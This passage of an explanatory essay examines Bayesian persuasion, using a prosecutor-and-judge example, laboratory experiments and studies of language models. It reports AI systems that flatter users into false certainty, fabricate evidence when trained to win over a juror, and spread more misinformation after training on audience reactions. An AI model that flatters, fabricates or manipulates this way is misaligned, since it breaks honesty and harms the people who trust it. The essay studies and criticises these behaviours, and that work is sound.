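A receiver who knows the scheme can still go wrong if her prior is mistaken. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) studies a receiver whose prior is wrong because she treats related facts as independent. In some cases, the sender can then be certain of getting the action he wants.

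Other senders choose the receiver's error themselves. In a variant of the model in *Persuasive Calibration* (2025), the sender picks both the scheme and how far each signal biases the receiver's belief. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study persuaders who take past data as given and propose the likelihoods for interpreting them. A prosecutor who can convince the judge of what "g" means has less need to control the test.

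### Why this is plainly deception

If the prosecutor tells the judge that the test never incriminates the innocent, he deceives her on any of the usual accounts. He knowingly makes a false statement and she believes it outright, so the case meets the traditional definition of deception, which fit poorly when the judge's posterior was 0.5. When the test incriminates an innocent defendant, she is also certain that the defendant is guilty, which is a false belief in any sense of the term.

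Even on Eilat and Neeman's account, the prosecutor now deceives the judge, although he did not when he was committed. The judge believes the rule prescribes "i" for every innocent defendant, which would put her probability of guilt at 0. If he sends "g" about an innocent defendant, her probability of guilt is 1 instead, the largest possible deception on their measure. He can also no longer reply that nothing is hidden, because she would interpret "g" differently if she knew how he produced it.

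The case is less clear if the prosecutor never said anything about the test and the judge assumed it was perfect. If he knows about her mistake and relies on it, whether his silence deceives her may depend on whether she was entitled to expect a correction, as a judge normally is from a prosecutor. If he doesn't know, her belief is still false and her verdicts are the same, but he has not intentionally deceived her about the test.

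## Do people and language models play the game as the theory predicts?

The prosecutor's scheme works only if he can find it and the judge can work out how strongly "g" indicates guilt. Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people can do this, and computer scientists have had language models play both roles. The experiments differ in how much the receiver knows about the scheme, and most measure the sender's success rather than how often a message causes the receiver to make a mistake.

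### The urn experiment

The experiment in *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) uses an urn with one red ball and two blue ones instead of a courtroom. The receiver guesses the color of a randomly drawn ball and earns $2 if she is right. The sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. A red ball corresponds to a guilty defendant, so the prior is 1/3 and the action threshold is 1/2. The sender's best scheme is to send the message "red" for every red ball and for half of the blue ones. A Bayesian receiver then guesses red in two thirds of rounds, and half of those guesses are wrong.

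The experiment's 384 subjects were all undergraduates at New York University. Each played one role for 25 paid rounds, with random new pairings and full feedback after every round. The sender used sliders to set the probability of each message for each color. The receiver saw these settings and stated her guess for every message she might get. She therefore knew the announced scheme but had to work out the posteriors herself.

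The message came from the sender's announced scheme with probability 0.2, 0.8 or 1, depending on the group. Otherwise it came from a version that the sender could secretly revise after seeing the ball, like the prosecutor who can sometimes tamper with the laboratory's report. In theory, the sender can persuade nobody if the probability of using the announced scheme is below 1/2.

The groups also differed in what a sender could say. In half of the groups, the sender could send any message about any ball. In the others, the software blocked false colors, so he could only name the true color or send a blank message.

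Theory predicts that this ban makes no difference if the sender is fully committed. He can send a blank message for every red ball and half of the blue ones, and say "blue" for the rest. The receiver's posterior after a blank is 1/2, so she guesses red. She is misled on just as many blue balls as before, though he makes no false statements.

### Do senders find the best scheme?

Most senders understood what commitment was for. In the working-paper version, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) measure how informative a scheme is by the correlation between the ball's color and the guess a perfect Bayesian would make. Theory predicts that revised schemes will be less informative than announced ones when false messages are allowed, and more informative when they are banned. With commitment of 0.8 and no ban, announced schemes scored 0.43 and revised ones 0.02, because senders who had seen a blue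 ball mostly said "red". Under the ban, announced schemes scored 0.83 and revised ones 0.99, because a sender who has seen a red ball benefits from proving it.

Fully committed senders were further from the predicted amounts. The best scheme scores 0.5. *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"* (Fréchette and colleagues, 2022) describes a simpler version with 70 subjects and only two messages, in which senders averaged 0.41. Senders did worse with the original three messages. About 64 percent of schemes in the simpler version were close to the best reply to receivers' actual behavior, compared with 44 percent in the original.

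Part of the shortfall comes from what Fréchette and colleagues call commitment blindness. Some senders choose the scheme that would be best if nothing bound them. They announce "red" for every ball when they can say anything, which conveys nothing, and reveal everything when the software blocks false colors. Fully committed senders therefore conveyed more information when false colors were blocked, although the theory predicts no difference. Fréchette and colleagues see this as a new reason to make false reports harder. An ideal sender could mislead just as often using only true statements and silence, but many real senders mislead less often under that restriction.

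Senders also adjusted too little to stricter receivers. In another version, with 72 subjects, the receiver earned $2 for correctly guessing blue but only 67 cents for correctly guessing red, which raised her threshold to 3/4. To compare the versions, Fréchette and colleagues measured how much higher a Bayesian's average posterior for red would be when the ball is red than when it is blue. This gap should have risen from 0.25 to 0.63, but it rose from 0.30 to 0.42, about a third of the predicted increase. Some senders kept using schemes that would persuade a Bayesian with a threshold of 1/2 but not one with a threshold of 3/4.

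Senders seem to do better when the task is easier. Fréchette and colleagues report that when Nguyen (2017) let senders choose from a short menu of ready-made schemes, a large fraction chose the one that was best given how receivers behaved. That scheme disclosed only part of the truth. Aristidou and colleagues (2019) built some of the predicted behavior into the task, and their senders' average strategies were close to the prediction. Those senders also gained more from receivers by controlling information than by offering money.

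### How much evidence do receivers demand?

Receivers responded to the evidence, but less sharply than the theory predicts. A Bayesian receiver guesses red if and only if her posterior probability of red is at least 1/2. The table shows how often real receivers guessed red in the two-message version.

| Correct posterior for red | After the message "red" | After the message "blue" |
|---|---|---|
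| At least 1/2 | 62% | 38% |
| Below 1/2 | 21% | 5% |

The name of the message clearly mattered to receivers, although it should not matter to someone who knows the scheme. Some receivers also guessed blue when the evidence for red was conclusive.

Receivers differed widely around these averages. Fréchette and colleagues estimated a threshold of evidence for each receiver and found that almost nine in ten followed such a threshold in more than 80 percent of their guesses. About a quarter had thresholds within five percentage points of what the same method would give for a Bayesian. The rest included skeptics, who demanded more evidence than they needed, and gullible receivers, who settled for less.

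These departures change the kind of mistake receivers make more than how many they make. Suppose a sender uses the theoretically best scheme for 300 rounds, with 100 red balls and 200 blue ones. He sends "red" for all the red balls and 100 of the blue ones. A Bayesian receiver guesses red 200 times and is wrong 100 times. If receivers instead guess red after 62 percent of the "red" messages and 5 percent of the "blue" ones, the results are as follows.

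| | Bayesian receiver | Response rates from the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Blue balls guessed red | 100 | 67 |
| Red balls guessed blue | 0 | 38 |
| All mistakes | 100 | 105 |
| Sender's success rate | 67% | 43% |

Misleading messages cause a third fewer wrong guesses of red, but receivers now miss 38 red balls. The total number of wrong guesses barely changes because the best scheme leaves the receiver with even odds, so she is as likely to be wrong whichever color she picks. The calculation is rough because the 62 percent covers every posterior from 1/2 upward. Receivers guessed red more often when the evidence was stronger, so the rate at exactly 1/2 was probably lower. Fréchette and colleagues' measures are mainly correlations, which both kinds of mistake lower, so they don't isolate the mistakes that misleading messages cause.

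The theory's central prediction held even with these imperfect receivers. A sender earned the least by revealing nothing, more by revealing everything, and the most by mixing truth with some misleading messages.

Receivers were most vulnerable when commitment was only 0.2 and senders could send false messages. Under those conditions, every receiver who departed from the Bayesian standard was gullible. This fits earlier experiments on cheap talk. Fréchette and colleagues note that senders in those experiments told more of the truth than theory predicts, and receivers trusted them too much.

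A receiver may also refuse to be persuaded for reasons other than errors in calculation. Au and Li (2018) added reciprocity, the wish to repay good or bad treatment, to the model and tested it in the laboratory. According to Fréchette and colleagues, the senders in Au and Li's experiment chose posteriors directly, so receivers did not have to apply Bayes' theorem. The results still departed from the standard theory.

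Reciprocity could plausibly matter because the prosecutor's best scheme gives him the whole gain and the judge none. Suppose she resents this and convicts only at a posterior of 0.6, although 0.5 would justify conviction. The prosecutor can then win at most 50 convictions per 100 defendants, 20 of them wrong, compared with 60 convictions before, 30 of them wrong. Her resentment has the same effect as a binding standard of proof, which she could not otherwise impose on herself.

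### What updating errors do to wrongful convictions

Economists often describe mistakes in updating with a formula named after David Grether. With two states, it says that

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β.

Bayes' theorem is the case where α and β are both 1. If β is below 1, the person reacts too little to evidence. If α is below 1, she gives too little weight to the prior, an error known as base-rate neglect.

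In the courtroom example, the judge convicts if her posterior odds of guilt are at least even. With prior odds of 3 to 7, this requires a likelihood ratio of at least (7/3)^(α/β). A prosecutor who knows her α and β can adjust his false positive rate to reach that ratio.

| Judge | Likelihood ratio needed | Innocent convicted, of 70 | All convictions, of 100 | Correct verdicts, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
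| Bayesian | 2.33 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| Reacts too little (β = 0.8) | 2.88 | 24 | 54 | 76 |
| Neglects the prior (α = 0.8) | 1.97 | 36 | 66 | 64 |

A judge who reacts too little to evidence does better than a perfect Bayesian, because the prosecutor has to give her stronger evidence. But a judge who neglects the prior does worse than she would with no investigation, even though she knows exactly how the scheme works.

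### Language models as the court

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to decide criminal cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose published proceedings run from 1674 to 1913. They divided each trial into separate pieces of evidence. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated how strongly each piece pointed toward or away from guilt, and its ratings agreed well with those of crowdworkers. The models acting as the court received only the descriptions of the evidence, in three equal batches. The evidence most favorable to conviction came first in one condition and last in the other.

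The table gives the conviction rates after the first batch, when the prompt told the models to update by Bayes' theorem.

| Model | Strongest evidence of guilt last | Strongest evidence of guilt first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56% | 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 47% |

At this stage the two columns are based on different evidence, and a Bayesian would also convict more often in the right-hand one, so these gaps are not errors in themselves. The smallest model stands out for its narrow gap.

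Cheng and colleagues report that the order of evidence still has some effect after the court has seen everything, although in theory it should have none. Conviction rates were significantly higher when the strongest evidence of guilt came first, for both large and small models, and instructions to follow Bayes' theorem did not remove the difference. The researchers compare this to people who commit to a view early and then discount weaker evidence against it.

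They also compared the models' stated beliefs with calculated posteriors, using trials in which the pieces of evidence were roughly independent. The correlation was moderate for large models and weaker for small ones. Large models therefore come close to Bayesian updating in the sense that their beliefs move in the right direction, and further on stronger evidence. The prosecutor's scheme requires more precision than this because it leaves the judge exactly at her threshold, where a small error in either direction decides the verdict.

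The wording of the prompt can greatly change a model's behavior. Cheng and colleagues found that when the strongest evidence came first, telling GPT-5 to keep its belief close to a fixed reference point cut its first-batch conviction rate from 87 to 26 percent. Small models followed such rules poorly until the researchers trained them by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the stated belief was to the one the rule required. On parameter values outside the training range, the average error of Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 0.266 to 0.170. Three small models improved by about a quarter on average.

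No model played the prosecutor in these trials, and the court eventually saw all the evidence. The court did not know a signaling scheme, so it had to judge from the text alone how likely such testimony would be if the defendant were guilty or innocent. The results are conviction rates. Wrongful convictions could not be counted from the trial transcripts, which record the verdict but not whether the defendant committed the crime.

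### Turning a scheme into text

A real prosecutor or referee writes sentences, and there are far too many possible texts to list in a table of probabilities. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, get around this by making the sender's strategy a set of writing instructions for a language model. An instruction might specify a positive tone, for example, or how much detail to give about a student's background. The receiver is also a language model with its own instructions. The method then searches for good instructions on both sides:

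1. Start with one instruction for each player.
2. Let the models play every combination and estimate the average payoffs.
3. Solve the resulting table as an ordinary game, which gives each player a mix of instructions.
4. Ask a language model to write a new instruction that does as well as possible against the other player's mix.
5. Add the new instructions to the table and repeat until the search finds no better ones.

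Li and colleagues represent commitment by copying the key parts of the sender's instructions into the receiver's prompt. They represent obedience by penalizing the sender for recommending actions that are bad for the receiver.

They tested the method on recommendation letters, police patrols and the prosecutor's courtroom, where the prosecutor now selects from existing evidence instead of designing an investigation. To compare the messages with the theory, they had another model score how strongly each one supported the student or accused the defendant, and the program rounded the score to one extreme or the other. The baselines were the calculated optimum and an earlier method based on reinforcement learning.

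Unlike most researchers working with language models, Li and colleagues count misleading reports. They record how often the sender describes an innocent defendant as guilty or a weak student as strong, and call this the probability of lying. Its theoretical optimum is 3/7 for the courtroom and 1/2 for the letters, where one student in three is strong. They report that their method reproduces the classic results. After ten rounds of search, the players could gain only about 0.1 by switching to their best replies. Senders also learned to describe every guilty defendant as guilty, as the theory requires, although a model without safety training did not always do so.

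It is less clear that the receiver knew the scheme, because an instruction to write positively does not reveal how often a weak student gets a strong letter. When Li and colleagues removed the sender's instructions from the receiver's prompt, the rate of lying hardly changed, although in theory a sender without commitment would call everyone guilty. Li and colleagues suggest that reputation took the place of commitment, since the sender in effect faces a series of receivers. The receiver may also have adapted to the sender's habits during the search.

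In another test, the same receiver played the sender repeatedly and remembered earlier rounds. Lying became more common at first, then declined as the receiver retaliated by ignoring the messages, and settled at a fairly low rate. Li and colleagues think this resembles bargaining more than one-sided commitment, because the receiver can refuse the sender's scheme.

### A persuader that announces its own scheme

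In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), by He, Liu and colleagues, the persuader describes its own scheme during the conversation, without any prior commitment. A car seller might say that if the car is bad, the buyer should assume an 80 percent chance that the seller is lying. He, Liu and colleagues argue that such an admission is more believable than a claim of perfect honesty.

In one of their scenarios, Alice wants Bob to try vertical farming. It has an 80 percent chance of working, which would gain him 1, and a 20 percent chance of failing, which would cost him 5. Without further information he expects to lose 0.2, so he should refuse. Under the scheme in the scenario, Alice always recommends the method if it will work and does so 30 percent of the time if it will fail. If she really followed this rule, Bob would gain by taking her advice:

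0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.5.

Nothing makes her follow it. The prompt tells the persuader to win Bob's acceptance, and the scenario gives the odds but not whether the method will work. A persuader that recommends the method every time gives Bob no information, so his expected payoff from accepting is still −0.2. If he believes the stated 30 percent, he accepts anyway, which puts him in the same position as the judge who wrongly believes that the prosecutor's test is perfect.

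The table shows how often receivers accepted across 1,000 scenarios when DeepSeek-V3.1 was the persuader. The receivers' prompts explained Bayesian persuasion. In the last column, neither side was given the odds and payoffs, so both had to infer them from the story.

| Persuader's message | Odds and payoffs supplied | Odds and payoffs inferred |
|---|---|---|
| States a scheme, with calculations | 98% | 89% |
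| States a scheme in everyday language | 85% | 98% |
| Simple appeal | 21% | 62% |
| Rhetorical appeal | 38% | 74% |

Receivers accept more often when the sender states its scheme clearly. To find out why, He and colleagues compared correct calculations with incorrect and irrelevant ones. Receivers who knew about Bayesian persuasion accepted 80 percent of the time when the calculations were correct, 56 percent when they were incorrect and 75 percent when they were irrelevant. They noticed wrong arithmetic, but irrelevant arithmetic persuaded them almost as often as correct arithmetic. He and colleagues conclude that an air of authority may account for more of the effect than correct Bayesian reasoning does.

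Another test tripled the receiver's possible loss. Accepting would then be a mistake for Bob even if Alice kept to her stated rule, because his expected payoff would be 0.8 − 0.06 × 15 = −0.1. Acceptance of messages with explicit calculations fell to 31 percent, but receivers still accepted half of the messages in everyday language. He and colleagues describe this as robustness, which is accurate from the persuader's point of view, but it means that receivers in Bob's position accept a bad deal.

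The receivers ranged from GPT-5 to models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and the small ones accepted almost anything. With the odds supplied, DeepSeek-V3.1's simple appeal persuaded Gemma 3 1B in 97 percent of cases and GPT-5 in 4 percent. Small models could also learn to persuade. Training on about 1,700 successful examples raised the smallest Qwen3 model's average success with explicit calculations from 51 to 95 percent. Twenty-five AI researchers compared messages without knowing which method had produced them and preferred the ones that stated a scheme 63 percent of the time, though they made no decisions with their own money.

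All these figures measure acceptance, not how many acceptances were mistakes. The receivers knew only the scheme that the persuader claimed to follow.

### Wording

Real receivers respond to the wording of a message, which the basic model treats as irrelevant. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025), by Duetting and colleagues, lets the sender choose this wording, or framing, as well. According to Cheng and colleagues, the paper uses language models to estimate what people will believe after a given framing, and analyzes when a sender can feasibly compute the best framing, alone or together with the best scheme.

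The courtroom example shows why the combination is powerful. Suppose the prosecutor's skillful description of the case raises the judge's starting probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.4, although the true share of guilty defendants is still 30 percent. She will now convict on a test that incriminates two thirds of the innocent, whereas the previous limit was 3/7. Of every 100 defendants, she convicts about 77, of whom about 47 are innocent. She is right in about 53 cases, compared with 70 if she had ignored both the description and the test. She knows how the test works and applies Bayes' theorem correctly, but the prosecutor's description has made her starting probability too high.

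### Training models to persuade

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained senders by reinforcement learning. They took claims from online debates and similar collections and had a sender argue for each claim to a receiver, which then chose one of seven positions. The receiver in their evaluations was Llama 3.1 8B. The sender's reward was its payoff from the chosen position minus the payoff it could have expected without sending a message. Among the untrained models, stronger ones such as DeepSeek-R1 gained the most. After training, the small Llama 3.2 3B made gains comparable to those of much larger models, and the improvement carried over to other receivers.

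Cheng and You also measured how much each message revealed. Forty-five people reviewed 149 conversations and judged that the receiver's beliefs generally changed in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. But the reward depends on the receiver's position, not on whether the claim is true, so it doesn't distinguish persuading her of something true from misleading her.

The receiver also saw only the message, not the scheme that produced it, and the sender wrote each message after learning the state. The receiver's parameters stayed fixed while the sender trained, so it could not learn to rely less on the messages as the sender's behavior changed. If a judge were fixed in this way, the prosecutor could report "g" about everyone, just as he can when the judge thinks the test is perfect.

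In newer work on the Old Bailey cases, Cheng and colleagues trained small models as prosecutors, some only against Bayesian courts and others against courts with a mixture of updating rules. The mixed training produced average belief changes 2.5 to 12 percent larger than the Bayesian-only training did, even when GPT-5 mini was the court. The trained prosecutors stressed causal links, anticipated counterarguments and handled weak evidence more carefully.

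Average belief change helps show how a sender succeeds. By Bayes plausibility, it is zero for a court that starts with the right prior, knows the sender's scheme and updates correctly. If a trained sender reliably raises the court's average belief in guilt above the true share of guilty defendants, it must be exploiting a mistake in the court's prior, its understanding of the scheme or its updating.

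## Does the model fit an AI trained to persuade?

The courtroom model assumes that something binds the sender to his scheme and that the receiver knows the scheme. An AI system that a company has trained to persuade nearly meets the first assumption but usually fails the second.

### Is a fixed model a commitment?

After training, a language model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) stay the same until someone changes them. The text so far determines a score for every possible next token, or piece of a word, and a fixed rule then selects one, often at random in proportion to the scores (Shkolnikov, 2026, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*). For any facts in the model's input, the weights therefore fix the probability of every possible reply, as a signaling scheme does. The selection rule also randomizes automatically, whereas the prosecutor would be tempted to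 cheat unless he were committed. Because the same weights serve many users, an outsider could estimate the scheme by sampling replies.

Fixed weights commit a model to a scheme, but the company that runs it can still change the scheme by replacing the weights or giving the model new instructions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compares the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which it estimates are equal in scale and differ only in the later stages of training. The older version shifted people's political opinions by 8.6 percentage points and the newer one by 11.8, but the newer version's share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Instructions also affected accuracy. When the newer version was told to persuade with facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent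 under other instructions.

A user sees neither kind of change. A judge who couldn't see which test the prosecutor had chosen would acquit even after "g", because she would assume the test always returned "g". If users reasoned like her, an AI with a hidden scheme would persuade nobody. In the experiments below, such an AI persuades many people, so users must either trust it for some other reason or fail to allow for how it selects what to say.

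### The case for cheap talk

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Truthful AI Advisors* that cheap talk is the better model. They argue that an AI adviser usually speaks after seeing the relevant facts and cannot bind itself to a policy that outsiders can verify. The timing argument is the weaker one, since a model's weights are set before each conversation. But an unverified policy gives the user no reason to believe the adviser, so the verification argument is harder to answer.

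Their benchmark uses the standard model of cheap talk, which the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. The state ω is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants her action to equal ω, and the sender wants it to equal ω + b, where b is his bias. Each player's loss is the square of the distance between the receiver's action and the action that player wants.

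In equilibrium, the sender can credibly reveal only which interval contains ω. With a bias of 0.12, there are at most two intervals, which meet at 0.26. The receiver chooses the midpoint of the interval the sender names, either 0.13 or 0.63. If ω is exactly 0.26, the sender wants an action of 0.38, which is halfway between the two midpoints, so he is indifferent. Below 0.26 he prefers to name the lower interval, and above it the higher one. As the bias shrinks, he can credibly name narrower intervals.

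Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the sender's role and collected 39,569 messages. The table shows how much the messages revealed about ω, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). It leaves out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format too often.

| Bias | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
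|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed far more than the theory predicts. They typically stated the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of the numbers they stated were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

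Lack of ability does not fully explain this, because the four reasoning models could name a correct interval when Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the equilibrium has. They did so in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did.

This evidence does not justify calling the models honest. The benchmark's receiver is a statistical program that learns how each model's messages relate to the truth, so it subtracts the exaggeration and recovers ω. At a bias of 0.12, a sender facing this receiver loses 0.0144 by revealing everything and would lose 0.0496 by playing the equilibrium. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that vagueness would not have helped the sender. But a user who took the number literally would choose ω + b, which is what the sender wants. The message therefore misleads users unless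 they know how much the model exaggerates.

So neither theory predicts what these models did. Cheap talk describes a user who can't verify the policy, and Bayesian persuasion describes what a company could achieve if she could verify it. A user who trusts a policy she doesn't know is most like the judge who wrongly believes the test is perfect.

### An AI that flatters

Chandra and colleagues model such a user. They study "delusional spiraling", in which long conversations with a chatbot leave someone confident in an outlandish belief, and they cite a count of almost 300 documented cases. They suspect it is caused by sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to confirm whatever the user says. Chatbots become sycophantic in training because users often give better ratings to replies they agree with.

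In the model, the user wonders which of two claims is true, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states one of the claims, chosen at random according to her current belief. If she thinks the false claim is 70 percent likely, she states it 70 percent of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two facts. Each fact independently points toward the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
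3. The bot reports one fact. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever will most strengthen the user's belief in the claim she just stated, inventing a fact if necessary. Otherwise it is impartial and reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates by Bayes' theorem, and the next round begins.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with the user starting at even odds. They counted how many conversations made the user 99 percent sure of the false claim at any point. Unlike the prosecutor, the bot isn't given the truth and isn't designed to produce any particular belief, so the user's false certainty is a by-product of replies chosen to please.

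The "naive" user believes that the bot is always impartial. If it is, her likelihoods are right and the earlier limit holds, so she becomes 99 percent sure of a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, or about 1.01 percent. The settings imply a slightly lower figure. Each misleading fact multiplies the odds of the false claim by 1.5, so to become 99 percent sure of it she must see 12 more misleading facts than accurate ones. The chance that this ever happens, however long the conversation, is (2/3)¹², or about 0.77 percent.

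The rate of false certainty rises with π and reaches 50 percent at π = 1, when the bot confirms everything she says and gives her no information about the truth. Her early guesses then determine which claim she ends up believing. The limit no longer applies because her likelihoods are wrong.

### Flattery with true facts only

Stopping the bot from inventing facts helps only partly. Chandra and colleagues simulated a "factual" sycophant, which can only choose between the two true facts it has drawn. It causes false certainty less often, but the rate still rises with π.

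The settings show why. Suppose the bot is always sycophantic. If the user states the false claim, it can support her unless both facts point toward the truth, so it reports a misleading fact with probability 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. If she states the true claim, it reports a misleading fact only when both facts are misleading, which has probability 0.16. Let q be her current probability for the false claim. The chance that the next fact misleads her is then

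0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q.

At even odds, the chance that the bot's fact pushes her further toward the falsehood is 0.4, the same as for an impartial bot. Once q exceeds about 0.71, the chance is more than one half. Although the bot never tells her anything untrue, a naive user in this position ends up 99 percent sure of the false claim in about 15 percent of conversations.

A user who knew that this bot always flatters would read the same facts differently. If she stated the false claim and heard a fact that supports it, she would multiply the claim's odds by 0.84/0.64, or about 1.31, whereas the naive user multiplies them by 1.5. If the bot offered no supporting fact, she would infer that it had found none and multiply the odds of the true claim by 0.36/0.16, or 2.25. When she updates with these likelihoods, the limit of one conversation in 99 holds again.

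### A user who suspects flattery

Chandra and colleagues' "informed" user knows less than that. She knows how the impartial and sycophantic strategies work but not the value of π. At first she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and she learns about the bot and the claim together.

Her suspicion helps a great deal, making false certainty rarer than for the naive user at every level of sycophancy, π. With a bot that can invent facts, false certainty is still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5 the rate falls, because she notices that the bot always agrees with her and stops trusting it. The factual sycophant is harder to detect. It significantly raises the rate of false certainty at every π of 0.2 or more, and does her more damage than a bot that invents facts. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50 to 70 percent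 for the sycophancy of leading models.

The informed user can exceed the limit of one in 99 with a particular bot, because her likelihoods are averages over all the values of π she considers possible. If someone picked the bot at random from that same range, the limit would hold for the average over all bots, but not for each one separately. For example, if the false-certainty rate were 4 percent for a quarter of the bots and zero for the rest, the average would be 1 percent, which is within the limit. A user who met one of the worse bots would still face four times the average risk.

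Chandra and colleagues compare this result to the prosecutor's success with a judge who knows his strategy, and write that their user also fully knows the chatbot's strategy. The comparison is loose, because the judge knows that the false positive rate is 3/7, while the user doesn't know π. But their main finding doesn't require her to become falsely certain more often than the limit allows. An impartial bot produces false certainty less often than that, so a flatterer can raise the rate even if she knows exactly how much it flatters.

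### What training for persuasion does to accuracy

These simulations assume a sycophantic bot. Experiments on real models show how training and instructions that favor persuasion affect what the models say.

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. The researchers used a model to check 466,769 of the AI systems' claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The checking model rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate.

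One method of making the models more persuasive was to generate at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and send the one that a second model predicted would change the person's mind most. For open-weight models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training the same models to imitate earlier successful conversations increased the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points but did not make the models more persuasive. The researchers also estimated that an AI combining all the most persuasive conditions would make 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 percent would be inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 percent.

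The falsehoods don't seem to persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended instead on the number of claims, and models that made more claims tended to get more wrong.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found the same pattern when they compared AI systems with crowdworkers, professional canvassers and champion debaters. The AI systems were more persuasive than every human group and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against it. Across the groups and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation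 in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent.

Listeners could hardly tell how inaccurate their partner's claims were. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

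For a Bayesian, a long list of supporting claims is strong evidence only if it would be harder to produce for a false conclusion than for a true one. An AI that can produce 37 claims for whichever side it is assigned removes most of that difference, so a listener who knew this would give little weight to the number of claims. We can't conclude that these listeners made a mistake, because agreeing with a policy is different from assigning a probability to a fact, and someone who learns new considerations may reasonably change her mind.

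### Training on the audience's reaction

Two other studies trained models directly on whether they won over an audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small open-weight models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages and, in one version, on the audience's stated reasons as well. GPT-4o compared each message with the product description, biography or news story it was based on and flagged the misleading ones. The table gives the share flagged before training and after the version that included the audience's reasons.

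| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasize the relative increases, which include a 189 percent rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. The absolute rates are much less dramatic. When populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior are included, the rates rose in nine of ten comparisons and fell in one, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The training also worked on human readers, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56 percent of 925 choices.

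*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger increase. It used the Old Bailey trials described earlier, with a small Qwen model as prosecutor and a larger one as juror. Over three rounds, the prosecutor argued for conviction from a fixed list of evidence. Its reward was the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for using the right format. Against a juror who started at 0.1, the smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised that probability by 0.49 initially and by 0.86 after 100 training steps. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

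The juror's average belief rose to about 0.96, which Bayes plausibility rules out for a juror who has the right prior, knows the prosecutor's policy and updates correctly. Some of the increase may be legitimate, because the experimenters chose the prior of 0.1. If most of these defendants were guilty, a prosecutor who explained the evidence better would also raise the juror's average belief. But with six fabrications per trial, better explanation is unlikely to account for the whole increase.

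Wei and colleagues also asked the prosecutor models whether their own fabricated claims were true. Models from later in training accepted more of the fabrications as real evidence, and errors were more common when the question came mid-argument. So some of the false claims may be mistakes, not deliberate lies. The prosecutor in the courtroom model always knows what his evidence is, but these AI models sometimes misidentify theirs, so training can make them mislead more often without making them intend to.

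### Would true and calibrated messages count as AI deception?

It is easy to condemn an AI for fabricating, but harder to judge one that says only true and calibrated things under a scheme that someone chose because it persuades people.

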